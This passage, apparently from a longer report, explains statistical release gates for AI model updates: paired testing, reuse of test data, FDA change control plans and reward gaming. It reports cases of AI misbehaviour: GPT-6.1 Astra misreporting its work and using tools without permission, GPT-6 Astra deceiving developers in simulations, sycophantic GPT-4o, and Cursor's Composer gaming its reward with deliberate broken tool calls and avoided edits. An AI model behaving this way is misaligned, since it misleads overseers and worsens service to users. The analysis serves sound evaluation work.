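Suppose the developers want to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 89%, with a 5% one-sided error rate and 80% power. If the two models answer separate sets of cases, each model needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases, or about 11,600. If both models answer the same cases, the difficulty of the cases no longer adds noise to the comparison. Let f be the share of cases that flip in either direction, and d the fall in accuracy. The number of cases is then

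n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (f − d²) / d²

In a suite of about 3,100 cases where 5% of the results flip, a one-percentage-point drop in accuracy would mean about 93 negative and 62 positive flips. If accuracy hadn't changed, the flips would divide roughly evenly, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about √155, or 12.4. The difference of 31 is 2.5 times that, which is above the threshold of 1.645 in McNemar's test.

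The saving depends on how similar the models are. If 10.4% of the results flip, as with Yan and colleagues' two networks, the suite needs about 6,400 cases. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, 18.8% would flip and the suite would need 11,600 cases again, though the developers could still use the same cases for both models.

A suite of 200 cases would miss the one-point fall about 84% of the time, even if only 5% of the results flipped. If the developers used a non-inferiority test, which passes a candidate only on evidence that it is no more than one point worse, they would again need about 3,100 cases for a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent.

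Each protected subgroup needs its own sample, however few users belong to it. Detecting a three-point fall takes about 340 cases if 5% of the results flip. A random sample of 3,100 everyday questions would contain only about 155 in Spanish, so the developers have to add more. Testing many subgroups also causes more false blocks, as testing many guardrail metrics does.

These tests measure only the net change, so they would never block the candidate that went from 90% to 91%. To block such an update, the developers need a separate limit on negative flips. The limit can't be zero, since Yan and colleagues found some negative flips in every update they measured. But 30 flips in 1,000 cases are few enough for a person to read and judge by severity, since one new error about a drug dose may matter more than 29 clumsy sentences.

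### Random answers and unreliable graders

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. If it gets a case right with probability p, the chance of a negative flip (a right answer followed by a wrong one) is p(1 − p). With 1,000 cases and p = 0.9 for each, an unchanged model would show about 90 negative flips. A model that always got the same 900 cases right and the other 100 wrong would also have 90% accuracy but would show none. The developers should therefore run the incumbent twice and compare the number of negative flips between those runs with the number between the incumbent and the candidate.

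They can also run every case k times with each model. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the incumbent's and the candidate's chances of getting case i right, the variance of the measured change in accuracy is

(1/n) × [ Var(qᵢ − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)) / k ]

Running each case more times reduces only the second term, which comes from randomness in the answers. The first term comes from the choice of cases, so only adding cases can reduce it.

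Randomness is especially a problem for rules that allow no failures. If the incumbent fails each of the 200 medical cases an average of once in 1,000 runs, a single pass through them has an 18% chance of blocking the incumbent. If developers respond by rerunning failed cases until they pass, a candidate that gives a dangerous answer to a case 30% of the time has a 97% chance of passing it within three attempts. It is safer to fix the number of runs in advance and count every failure.

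Model graders add errors. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A true fall in accuracy from 90% to 89% then appears as a fall from 86.5% to 85.65%. The grader's mistakes also create false flips. If the mistakes are independent from one answer to the next, about 14% of the recorded results flip instead of 5%, and the paired comparison needs about 12,000 cases instead of 3,100.

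A larger suite won't help if the grader is biased toward one model. If the candidate writes longer answers, and the grader accepts 20% of its wrong answers because they look thorough, the candidate scores 86.75% and appears slightly better than the incumbent, although it is worse. People can detect this bias by grading a sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote each one.

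### A prompt change that passed

An instruction to write more briefly was one of three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026, though it had passed several weeks of Anthropic's tests. It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, not the model's weights. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. The company released the instruction with the new model on 16 April.

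While investigating users' complaints, engineers used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of removing each line from the prompt. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say how many cases it had. A score can fall by chance when developers run many evaluations, but that is less likely here because the score fell for two models. The original tests may have been large enough, since a few hundred paired cases can be enough to detect a three-point fall. More probably, they missed it because they lacked the kind of task that the instruction damaged.

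An earlier change went wrong because Anthropic misjudged how much intelligence users would give up for speed. In March, it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays, which the company considered a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

Anthropic now runs a broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version of the product as the public. During the investigation, it tested its automated code reviewer on the code changes that caused the bug in idle sessions. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

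Developers can test a regression suite in the same way, by running it on past candidates that turned out to be harmful and counting how many it blocks. They should leave out any cases they added because of those failures, or the suite will look better than it is.

### A release that tests stopped

In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Wall Street Journal, 28 September), Zeff (2026) reported that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

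The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, so an average over all its abilities might well have risen. One of its faults may have had the same cause as the improvement. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behavior.

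Little is public about the criteria. Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but Beaumont doesn't report which tests it failed, by how much, or what score it needed. OpenAI has published more general documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's practices together with its older Preparedness Framework, which covers the most serious risks. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the work into containing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them in internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release.

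Without the scores and thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether a fixed rule blocked GPT-6.1 Astra or managers weighed the evidence case by case. They also can't judge whether it was a false block. Complaints may eventually expose a harmful model that passes, but there is no record of how an unreleased model would have affected users.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, a commentary for the news site Transformer, Jackson (2026) agrees with the decision but objects that OpenAI made it alone. Companies have strong financial reasons to release their best models, and some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough. If companies published their thresholds before testing, outsiders could at least check whether the companies had kept to them.

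Comparing a candidate with its predecessor is also a weak standard if the predecessor is unsafe. Jackson cites an AISI report from the same day on GPT-6 Astra, the most recently released version. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, for example by inventing identities to deceive developers and sending malicious code to open-source projects. A candidate that did this as often would show no regression. For serious harms, a suite therefore needs absolute limits as well as comparisons with the predecessor.

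OpenAI plans to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. Closely related candidates will probably face many of the same tests, and a suite becomes less reliable as developers reuse it.

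## Using the same gate many times

A release gate can have a low error rate for a single candidate and still let a system get worse over a year of updates. Each harmful candidate has some chance of passing by luck, so testing more of them makes it more likely that at least one is released. Candidates can also become fitted to the test, so that their scores rise without any benefit to users. And if the gate allows a small loss at each update, the losses can add up over many updates.

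| Problem | Do new test data for every candidate prevent it? | Does comparing every candidate with the original model prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky passes add up | No | No |
| Candidates become fitted to the test | Yes | No |
| Small permitted losses accumulate | No | Yes, but later improvements can still be lost |

### Lucky passes

Suppose each harmful candidate has a 5% chance of passing. After 20 harmful candidates, the chance that at least one has passed is 64%. The chance is the same when developers test all 20 at once, but when they test candidates one after another, users receive every candidate that passes. If 10% of candidates are harmful, a company that tests one candidate every five hours will test about 20 harmful ones in six weeks.

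The 64% figure assumes that the candidates' luck is independent. If the developers reuse the same test cases, similar candidates tend to be lucky together. The chance of at least one false pass is then lower, but the expected number is still one, so false passes come in clusters.

The developers could apply the Bonferroni correction to a whole year of releases. With 1,750 candidates and a total risk of 5%, each candidate would have to clear the threshold by 4.0 standard errors instead of 1.6. To keep the same 80% chance of passing a good candidate, each test would need about 3.8 times as much data. Collecting that much may be practical for thumbs-up ratings, but much less so for answers that a doctor has to grade.

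When a system runs indefinitely, developers can't divide a fixed error budget equally among the candidates because there is no final number of them. If they spread the budget over an endless sequence instead, later candidates get such small shares that almost none pass. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) avoids this by limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test leaves the window. The paper's limit of 0.2 expected bad approvals per 15 rounds still permits about two in 150 rounds.

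### How a pass or a fail reveals the test

Even when the test cases are secret, developers usually learn whether a candidate passed, and this alone can be enough to fit later candidates to the test. Suppose a hidden suite has 1,000 cases, the incumbent gets 900 right, and the gate passes any candidate with a higher score. A developer tries a series of small random changes, each of which fixes about five cases, breaks about five others, and has no overall effect on users. The developer keeps each change that passes and discards the rest. Each attempt adds about one case to the score on average, so after 20 attempts the score is about two percentage points higher.

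When a system retrains from its incumbent policy, only a candidate that passes the gate becomes the starting point for the next one. The gate's decisions therefore influence later candidates even if no developer looks at those decisions.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who exploits the gate's decisions. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer repeatedly changed the weight of an irrelevant variable, moving it in the same direction as long as the candidates passed. They made 50 attempts, all tested on the same 100 cases, and each test had a 10% error rate.

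In 75% of the runs, the gate approved at least one inferior model. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had really fallen by 0.025 on average. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

The 75% alone doesn't show that the candidates had overfit the test, because 50 tests with a 10% error rate would produce many lucky passes anyway. The gap between the reported and true AUC is better evidence. The test set was very small and the developer was trying to overfit, so ordinary developers would probably overfit the test less.

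### The data that ease.ml/ci needs

In software engineering, continuous integration means automatically testing every change to a program. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that does this for models and tracks how often the developers have used a test set.

The people responsible for the gate write down a condition, such as "the new model is at least two points more accurate than the old one". They also choose an error tolerance ε, a permitted failure probability δ, and the number H of candidates they want to test. The system calculates how many labelled cases they need. After H tests, it alerts them that they need a new test set, and the developers can then use the old one themselves.

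With probability at least 1 − δ, every decision is correct to within the tolerance. If a result is too close to the threshold to call, the system either fails the candidate to avoid false passes or passes it to avoid false blocks, depending on which was chosen in advance.

To measure one model's accuracy to within ε, the basic version uses Hoeffding's inequality:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

With a tolerance of one percentage point and δ = 0.0001, testing one model requires about 46,000 cases. If the developers don't learn the results, testing H models requires only replacing δ with δ/H. For 32 models, the number of cases rises to about 63,000.

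This correction isn't enough when the developers learn each result, because the second candidate may then depend on how the first one did on these particular cases. Renggli and colleagues solve the problem by considering every candidate that the developers might ever submit. Suppose the developers' next candidate depends only on the starting model and the passes and fails so far. There are at most 2^H possible histories of passes and fails, and a fixed candidate for each. The test set is large enough if it is accurate for all of these candidates at once, so δ/2^H replaces δ:

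n = (H · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

32 tests have about 4.3 billion possible histories, but the formula uses only the logarithm of this number. The table gives the number of cases needed with δ = 0.0001.

| | One model's accuracy, within 1 point | Difference between two models, within 1 point | Difference between two models, within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 test | 46,000 | 198,000 | 7,900 |
| 32 tests, results withheld from developers | 63,000 | 267,000 | 10,700 |
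| 32 tests, pass or fail reported each time | 157,000 | 642,000 | 25,700 |
| 32 tests, each with new cases | 2.0 million | 8.6 million | 342,000 |

In the first column, each reported pass or fail requires about 3,500 extra cases. If the results stay secret, 3,500 extra cases are enough to double the total number of tests. By the same argument, more detailed feedback would require more cases, about 35,000 extra per test for a score with 1,000 possible values. The argument no longer applies if the developers can read the cases their candidate failed.

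Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable, because two to four engineers could produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. Labeling medical answers would take far longer.

If the two models disagree on at most 10% of cases, the comparison is less noisy, and 67,000 cases are enough for 32 tests with feedback and a one-point tolerance. The developers can measure disagreement without labels and only have to label the cases on which the models disagree. Renggli and colleagues calculate that this takes 2,188 labels per candidate, but their formula doesn't correct for repeated use. Correcting for 32 reported results would raise the number to about 6,800. The method suits models that choose from a fixed list of answers. Two chat assistants hardly ever give identical replies, so somebody would have to grade the replies to find out where the models really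 differ.

Another option is to replace the test set as soon as a candidate passes. Until then, every result the developers have seen is "fail", so there are only H possible histories and 63,000 cases are enough for the one-model test. This works well when few candidates pass, but a gate that passes most nightly updates would need a new test set almost every night.

Renggli and colleagues tried the system on eight successive models from a competition to recognise emotions in text. Hoeffding's inequality would have required about 44,000 cases for a two-point tolerance and 99.8% reliability, but the improved methods needed no more than the 5,509 available. All three versions of the gate ended with the seventh model instead of the eighth, consistent with the models' test accuracy. The trial provides little evidence of how well the system withstands overfitting, because it covered one short sequence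 of models whose developers had received no feedback from the test.

### Getting more out of a small test set

A correction for 2^H histories is very strict when most candidates are good or closely resemble each other. Feng, Pennello and colleagues make it less strict by recycling the error budget, so that when a candidate passes, its share goes to later candidates. This is valid because the guarantee limits the chance of at least one false pass in the sequence. If the candidate deserved to pass, the test made no error and its share is unused. If it didn't, the sequence already contains a false pass, and later ones don't change whether it has any.

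Some corrections for repeated testing account for the fact that similar candidates tend to get similar errors from the same test data. In one version, the developers describe in advance how they would update the model if they ignored the test results. The correction becomes less strict the closer the real candidates stay to this plan, but the guarantee holds even if the candidates depart from it.

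In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 chances to submit an update, the Bonferroni correction approved two updates on average. Recycling raised this to 4.5, and the version with an advance plan approved 5.5. The final AUC was 0.75 with the Bonferroni correction and 0.80 with the plan. In the earlier simulation with the overfitting developer, all these methods kept the chance of any false pass to 10%. An advance plan suits a nightly retraining script because its developers can specify the whole procedure beforehand, although the script would produce 15 updates in only about two weeks.

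### Small losses that accumulate

Suppose the original model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the gate permits each update to be one percentage point worse than the model it replaces. After ten updates, accuracy could be 80%, even if the gate never made a mistake. If the developers compared every candidate with the original instead, accuracy could fall no lower than 89%.

A non-inferiority test is unlikely to allow a loss of the full point at every update, since a candidate exactly one point worse passes only 5% of the time, but smaller losses pass more often. If the test has an 80% chance of passing a candidate as good as the incumbent, it has a 34% chance of passing a candidate half a point worse. With a stream of such candidates, the released policy would lose ten points after about 58 tests, or 12 days at one test every five hours.

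If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved, approved drugs can gradually get worse, a problem drug researchers call "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon argue that the risk is greater for medical software because companies can update it quickly and easily.

They simulated updates to a model that diagnoses a disease. They measured its sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other. They compared several approval rules in different situations, with 50 runs of each:

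- In the gradual decline, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. Each step was acceptable, but two steps together lowered both measures by 1.25 points. The simulation lasted 200 rounds.
- In the rise and fall, candidates improved for 15 rounds, then alternately got worse and better every ten rounds.
- In the steady learning, the developer retrained the model on a growing body of data for 40 rounds.

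The table shows sensitivity. The results for specificity were similar, except that specificity was higher during the steady learning.

| Approval rule | Gradual decline, at the end | Rise and fall, at the end | Steady learning, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
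| Compare with the latest approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with all approved models and limit the number of errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the gradual decline, comparing each update with the latest approved model led to about nine approvals and a loss of about seven points on both measures. Feng, Emerson and Simon report that this rule consistently produced bio-creep. The other two comparisons led to only about one approval each, and performance hardly changed.

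Comparing candidates only with the original model did badly in the rise and fall, because once the model had become much better than the original, a candidate could lose most of that improvement and still pass. This rule approved more than 40 updates, and in the worst window about six of them were bad. Comparing candidates with every approved model prevented both kinds of loss.

Error control delays updates. When learning was steady, every rule that allowed updates eventually reached a sensitivity of about 95%, but under error control patients had a less accurate model in the meantime. Average sensitivity was 1.5 points lower with error control than with a comparison to the latest model, and almost ten points lower than with no gate. When every candidate was four points better than the current model on both measures, the gap between error control and the latest-model rule was 1.8 points.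 A second error-controlling rule, which gained extra budget whenever a model proved clearly better than its predecessors, reduced the gap to 1.4 points.

The researchers designed some of these situations to cause trouble, so the results don't show how common bio-creep is in practice. They also assumed that the patient population stayed the same and that new data arrived for each round of tests. Approval rules are harder to design for changing conditions. The researchers conclude that their two error-controlling rules can't limit errors indefinitely without greatly slowing improvement. They suggest that one possible solution is a thorough expert review every couple of years, with an automatic gate in between.

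### A gate with legal force

In the United States, makers of medical software can get a gate approved in advance. A company normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before significantly changing a medical device. If the FDA has authorised a "predetermined change control plan", the company can make the changes described in the plan without applying again. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised such plans through all three of its main approval routes.

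The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how they will be developed, tested and introduced, and their likely benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers labelling and explains when a change still requires a new application.

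The previous version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024), describes the same three parts and covers the tests in detail. The company should define its acceptance criteria, performance measures and statistical tests for each planned change before making it. The company proposes its own pass mark and explains the clinical reasons for it, and the FDA reviews it with the rest of the plan. The FDA doesn't prescribe a general pass mark.

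If an update misses the criteria, the company should record the failure and not release the update. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the update, such as a computer breaking down during the test. But a company that looked for such causes only after failures would give bad updates extra chances to pass.

To limit overfitting, the FDA's 2024 text also says that companies should keep test data separate from development. If they plan to use the same test data several times, the FDA asks how they will keep developers from learning too much about it. Companies should also compare each modified device with both the original and the most recent modified version. As in the simulations, comparing with the original guards against losses that accumulate over many updates, and comparing with the most recent version guards against losing recent improvements.

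The underlying law limits bio-creep between products. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the maker of the new device must compare the new device with the version of the existing one from before any changes under the plan. A modified version can become the standard of comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

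The guidance isn't binding, but selling a device that departs from its authorised plan would generally be illegal, and the FDA could seize the product or seek an injunction. AI companies' own release thresholds usually have no comparable outside review.

Regulators are still extending the approach. In 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published guidance on change control plans for software. The guidance aims to make national rules more alike, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before approval and monitor them afterwards. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

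## When the reward can be gamed

A company can't directly record whether a reply served the user well, so it records a proxy reward, such as a thumbs-up. A model games the reward when it raises the proxy without serving users better, for example by flattering them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*).

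When a policy can game the reward, its score may not measure what matters. Larger samples and stricter confidence bounds don't fix this, because the score may already be an accurate estimate of the proxy reward.

### A gate that uses the training reward

Suppose users press the thumbs-up button after 70% of helpful replies and 30% of unhelpful ones, and flattery adds 20 percentage points to either rate. The incumbent never flatters and is helpful 60% of the time, so its thumbs-up rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. The company has two candidates:

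- The honest candidate never flatters and is always helpful. Its thumbs-up rate is 0.70.
- The flattering candidate always flatters and is helpful only half the time. Its thumbs-up rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

A gate based on thumbs-ups cannot distinguish these two candidates, though one is much better than the incumbent and the other is worse. More data only narrows the confidence interval around 0.70 for both.

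In general, let R be the recorded reward, U the true benefit to the user, and B = R − U the difference between them. If V_R, V_U and V_B are the averages of these quantities under a policy, then

V_R(π) − V_R(π₀) = [V_U(π) − V_U(π₀)] + [V_B(π) − V_B(π₀)]

where π is the candidate and π₀ the incumbent. Unlimited data would give the left-hand side exactly, but wouldn't show how it divides between the two terms on the right. This applies equally to an estimate from logged data, a canary release that compares thumbs-up rates, and a regression suite graded by the model that supplied the training reward.

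Training also makes a pass less informative. The developers trained the candidate to raise R, so they should expect a high R whether it became more helpful or more flattering. The gate can still block a candidate whose training failed or that only memorised the logged ratings.

Many developers train against a reward model that predicts users' ratings. They can use fresh ratings from real users to detect when a candidate policy exploits the reward model's mistakes, but not when it exploits mistakes the users make in rating.

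### Selecting on an imperfect score

Even without any training, choosing the candidate with the highest score exaggerates the gain. Let a candidate's score be S = X + Z, where X is its true quality and Z an independent error, both normally distributed and measured from their averages. Gao and colleagues give the expected quality of a candidate with score s:

E[X | S = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

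If the variances are equal, this is s/2, because X and Z then have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way. So on average, half of any selected gain is error.

Suppose a company has 20 candidate policies whose true quality has a standard deviation of one point, and the errors in their scores have the same standard deviation. On average, the highest score will be about 2.6 points above the mean, but the policy with that score will be only about 1.3 points better than the mean. A policy that scores one point above the mean has a 24% chance of being worse than the mean.

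Retesting the winning candidate on fresh data removes the luck that inflates the best of many noisy estimates. It doesn't remove the error from a gamed reward, because that error comes from how the candidate behaves. For example, a model that gets high ratings by flattering users will flatter the next sample of users too.

Selection of this kind is still worthwhile because a higher score always means higher expected quality. On average, the developers get only half the estimated improvement, but they don't make the policy worse.

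### Why training can do worse than selection

Training changes the model in whatever way raises the score, rather than only choosing among existing candidates. The model can therefore end up producing replies very different from those on which anyone checked the score.

Suppose the true quality of an answer is L − L²/8, where L is its length in hundreds of words. Quality rises up to 400 words, then falls to zero at 800. If the logged answers are all about 100 words long, a reward model might learn the straight line that fits there, 0.125 + 0.75L. Choosing the longest of the logged answers would improve quality slightly, but training against the reward model would push the length up without limit. The model would predict a quality of 6.1 at 800 words, where the true quality is zero.

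Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect in language models. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell. The researchers described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. (It is the average logarithm of the importance weight, taken over the new policy's own replies.) The gains in gold score were approximately

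best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and has vanished at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it vanishes at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. A developer who looked only at the proxy would have no sign of having passed the peak.

Best-of-n is a form of selection, so selection can also over-optimize the reward when it is intense enough. But best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence from that policy grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the result of the last one.

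Larger proxies and more data gave better results. Penalizing divergence, a common precaution, worked no better in this experiment than stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues also analysed what happens if developers repeatedly collect fresh labels and train a new proxy. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same total distance into k rounds adds βd·log k to the final gold score. This is encouraging for a company that retrains every night on new feedback, but fresh labels only correct the proxy where it disagrees with the people or model supplying them. If users reward flattery, a proxy retrained on their feedback will reward it too. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and what people intend as the main limitation of their study.

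*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of replies didn't eliminate the pattern and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of feedback can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible replies are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons between replies and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain is at most

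σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. If p is 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 raises the second limit by only 2.6%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget that grows like log(pM). A release gate could enforce such a budget by blocking any candidate that has moved too far, without judging its replies. The developers would have to measure the distance from a fixed reference model, because nightly steps could add up even if each stayed within a limit. The budget wouldn't stop every kind of gaming, because a well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour within a small budget, as Gao and colleagues point out.

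Developers also can't expect to find a proxy that is immune to gaming. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and others that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy that can't be gamed must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

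The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory, and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose this version. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In an A/B test of these, users preferred the replies from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return each day when they used it.

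| Evidence before release | Result | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | None of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Among the highest scores of the candidates | The blocking tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| A/B test | Users liked the model and came back more often | Flattery can raise both measures |
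| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that something was off | The company gave more weight to the users' reactions |

The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company knew of the unease and released the update because users in the test had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

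The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise, including a reply that said a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback restored a version from late March, called GG, which was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A gate that compared the next candidate with GG would therefore have set too low a standard.

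OpenAI now treats deception, unreliability, hallucination and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

The A/B test had enough data and correctly showed that users liked the model. It failed as a check on the update because the developers had trained the model partly on whether users liked it.

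### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's coding model Composer learns from its users much more often. As Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026, the company collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs the new version on its evaluation suites and releases it if there are no significant regressions. Cursor keeps the cycle this short partly because nearly all the training data then come from the version being trained, which lowers the risk of over-optimisation.

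The test suites are partly independent of users' reactions. One of them, CursorBench, contains tasks from the company's own engineers. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), half of these tasks require changes to at least 181 lines of code, and the tests also assess code quality and how the model interacts with people. In the A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits were more likely to remain in the code and users complained less often, and delays also fell by 10.3%.

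Even so, Composer found two ways to game its reward. The first was to make a broken tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer never received a negative reward for these failures.

This trick would also inflate the success rate measured by a gate that discarded the same records. Suppose the model succeeds at 60 of 100 tasks and makes a broken call in 20 of the 40 it would fail. Discarding those 20 records leaves 60 successes and 20 failures, so the apparent success rate rises from 60% to 75%, although the model has solved no additional tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

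Composer's other trick was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but the reward gave the model no incentive to return to editing, however rarely it edited. Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they hadn't noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward.

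The share of edits that remain in the code wouldn't expose a model that avoids risky edits by asking questions. Suppose half of all tasks need safe edits, 80% of which last, and half need risky ones, 50% of which last. If a model always edits, 65% of its edits last. If it asks a question instead of editing in half of the risky cases, that share rises to 70%, but the number of lasting edits falls from 65 to 52.5 per 100 tasks.

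### Do real users make gaming harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that learning from real use gives a model more opportunities to game its reward. But they argue that gaming is harder to get away with in real use, because a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done are less forgiving. They say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it by definition makes the model better.

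That last statement is true, but it assumes the point in dispute. The two tricks show that Composer's reward did not fully capture what users wanted. Cursor says it caught the decline in editing through its own monitoring, not through user complaints. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the company discovered the broken tool calls.

The argument is strongest for faults that users immediately notice and dislike, such as code that doesn't run. Public complaints, for example, ended the GPT-4o update within days. The argument is weaker when gaming the reward pleases people, as an experiment at Meta shows.

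In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a "Love" reaction, a heart that only about 0.1% of replies receive. They tested the model on ten versions of the chatbot that had not been directly optimised for hearts. Its average prediction on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests. They concluded that the reward model was highly useful for gating releases, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

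They then used the same reward model to train two new versions and compared them with a baseline in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

| | Baseline | Moderate version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

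Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished talking. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

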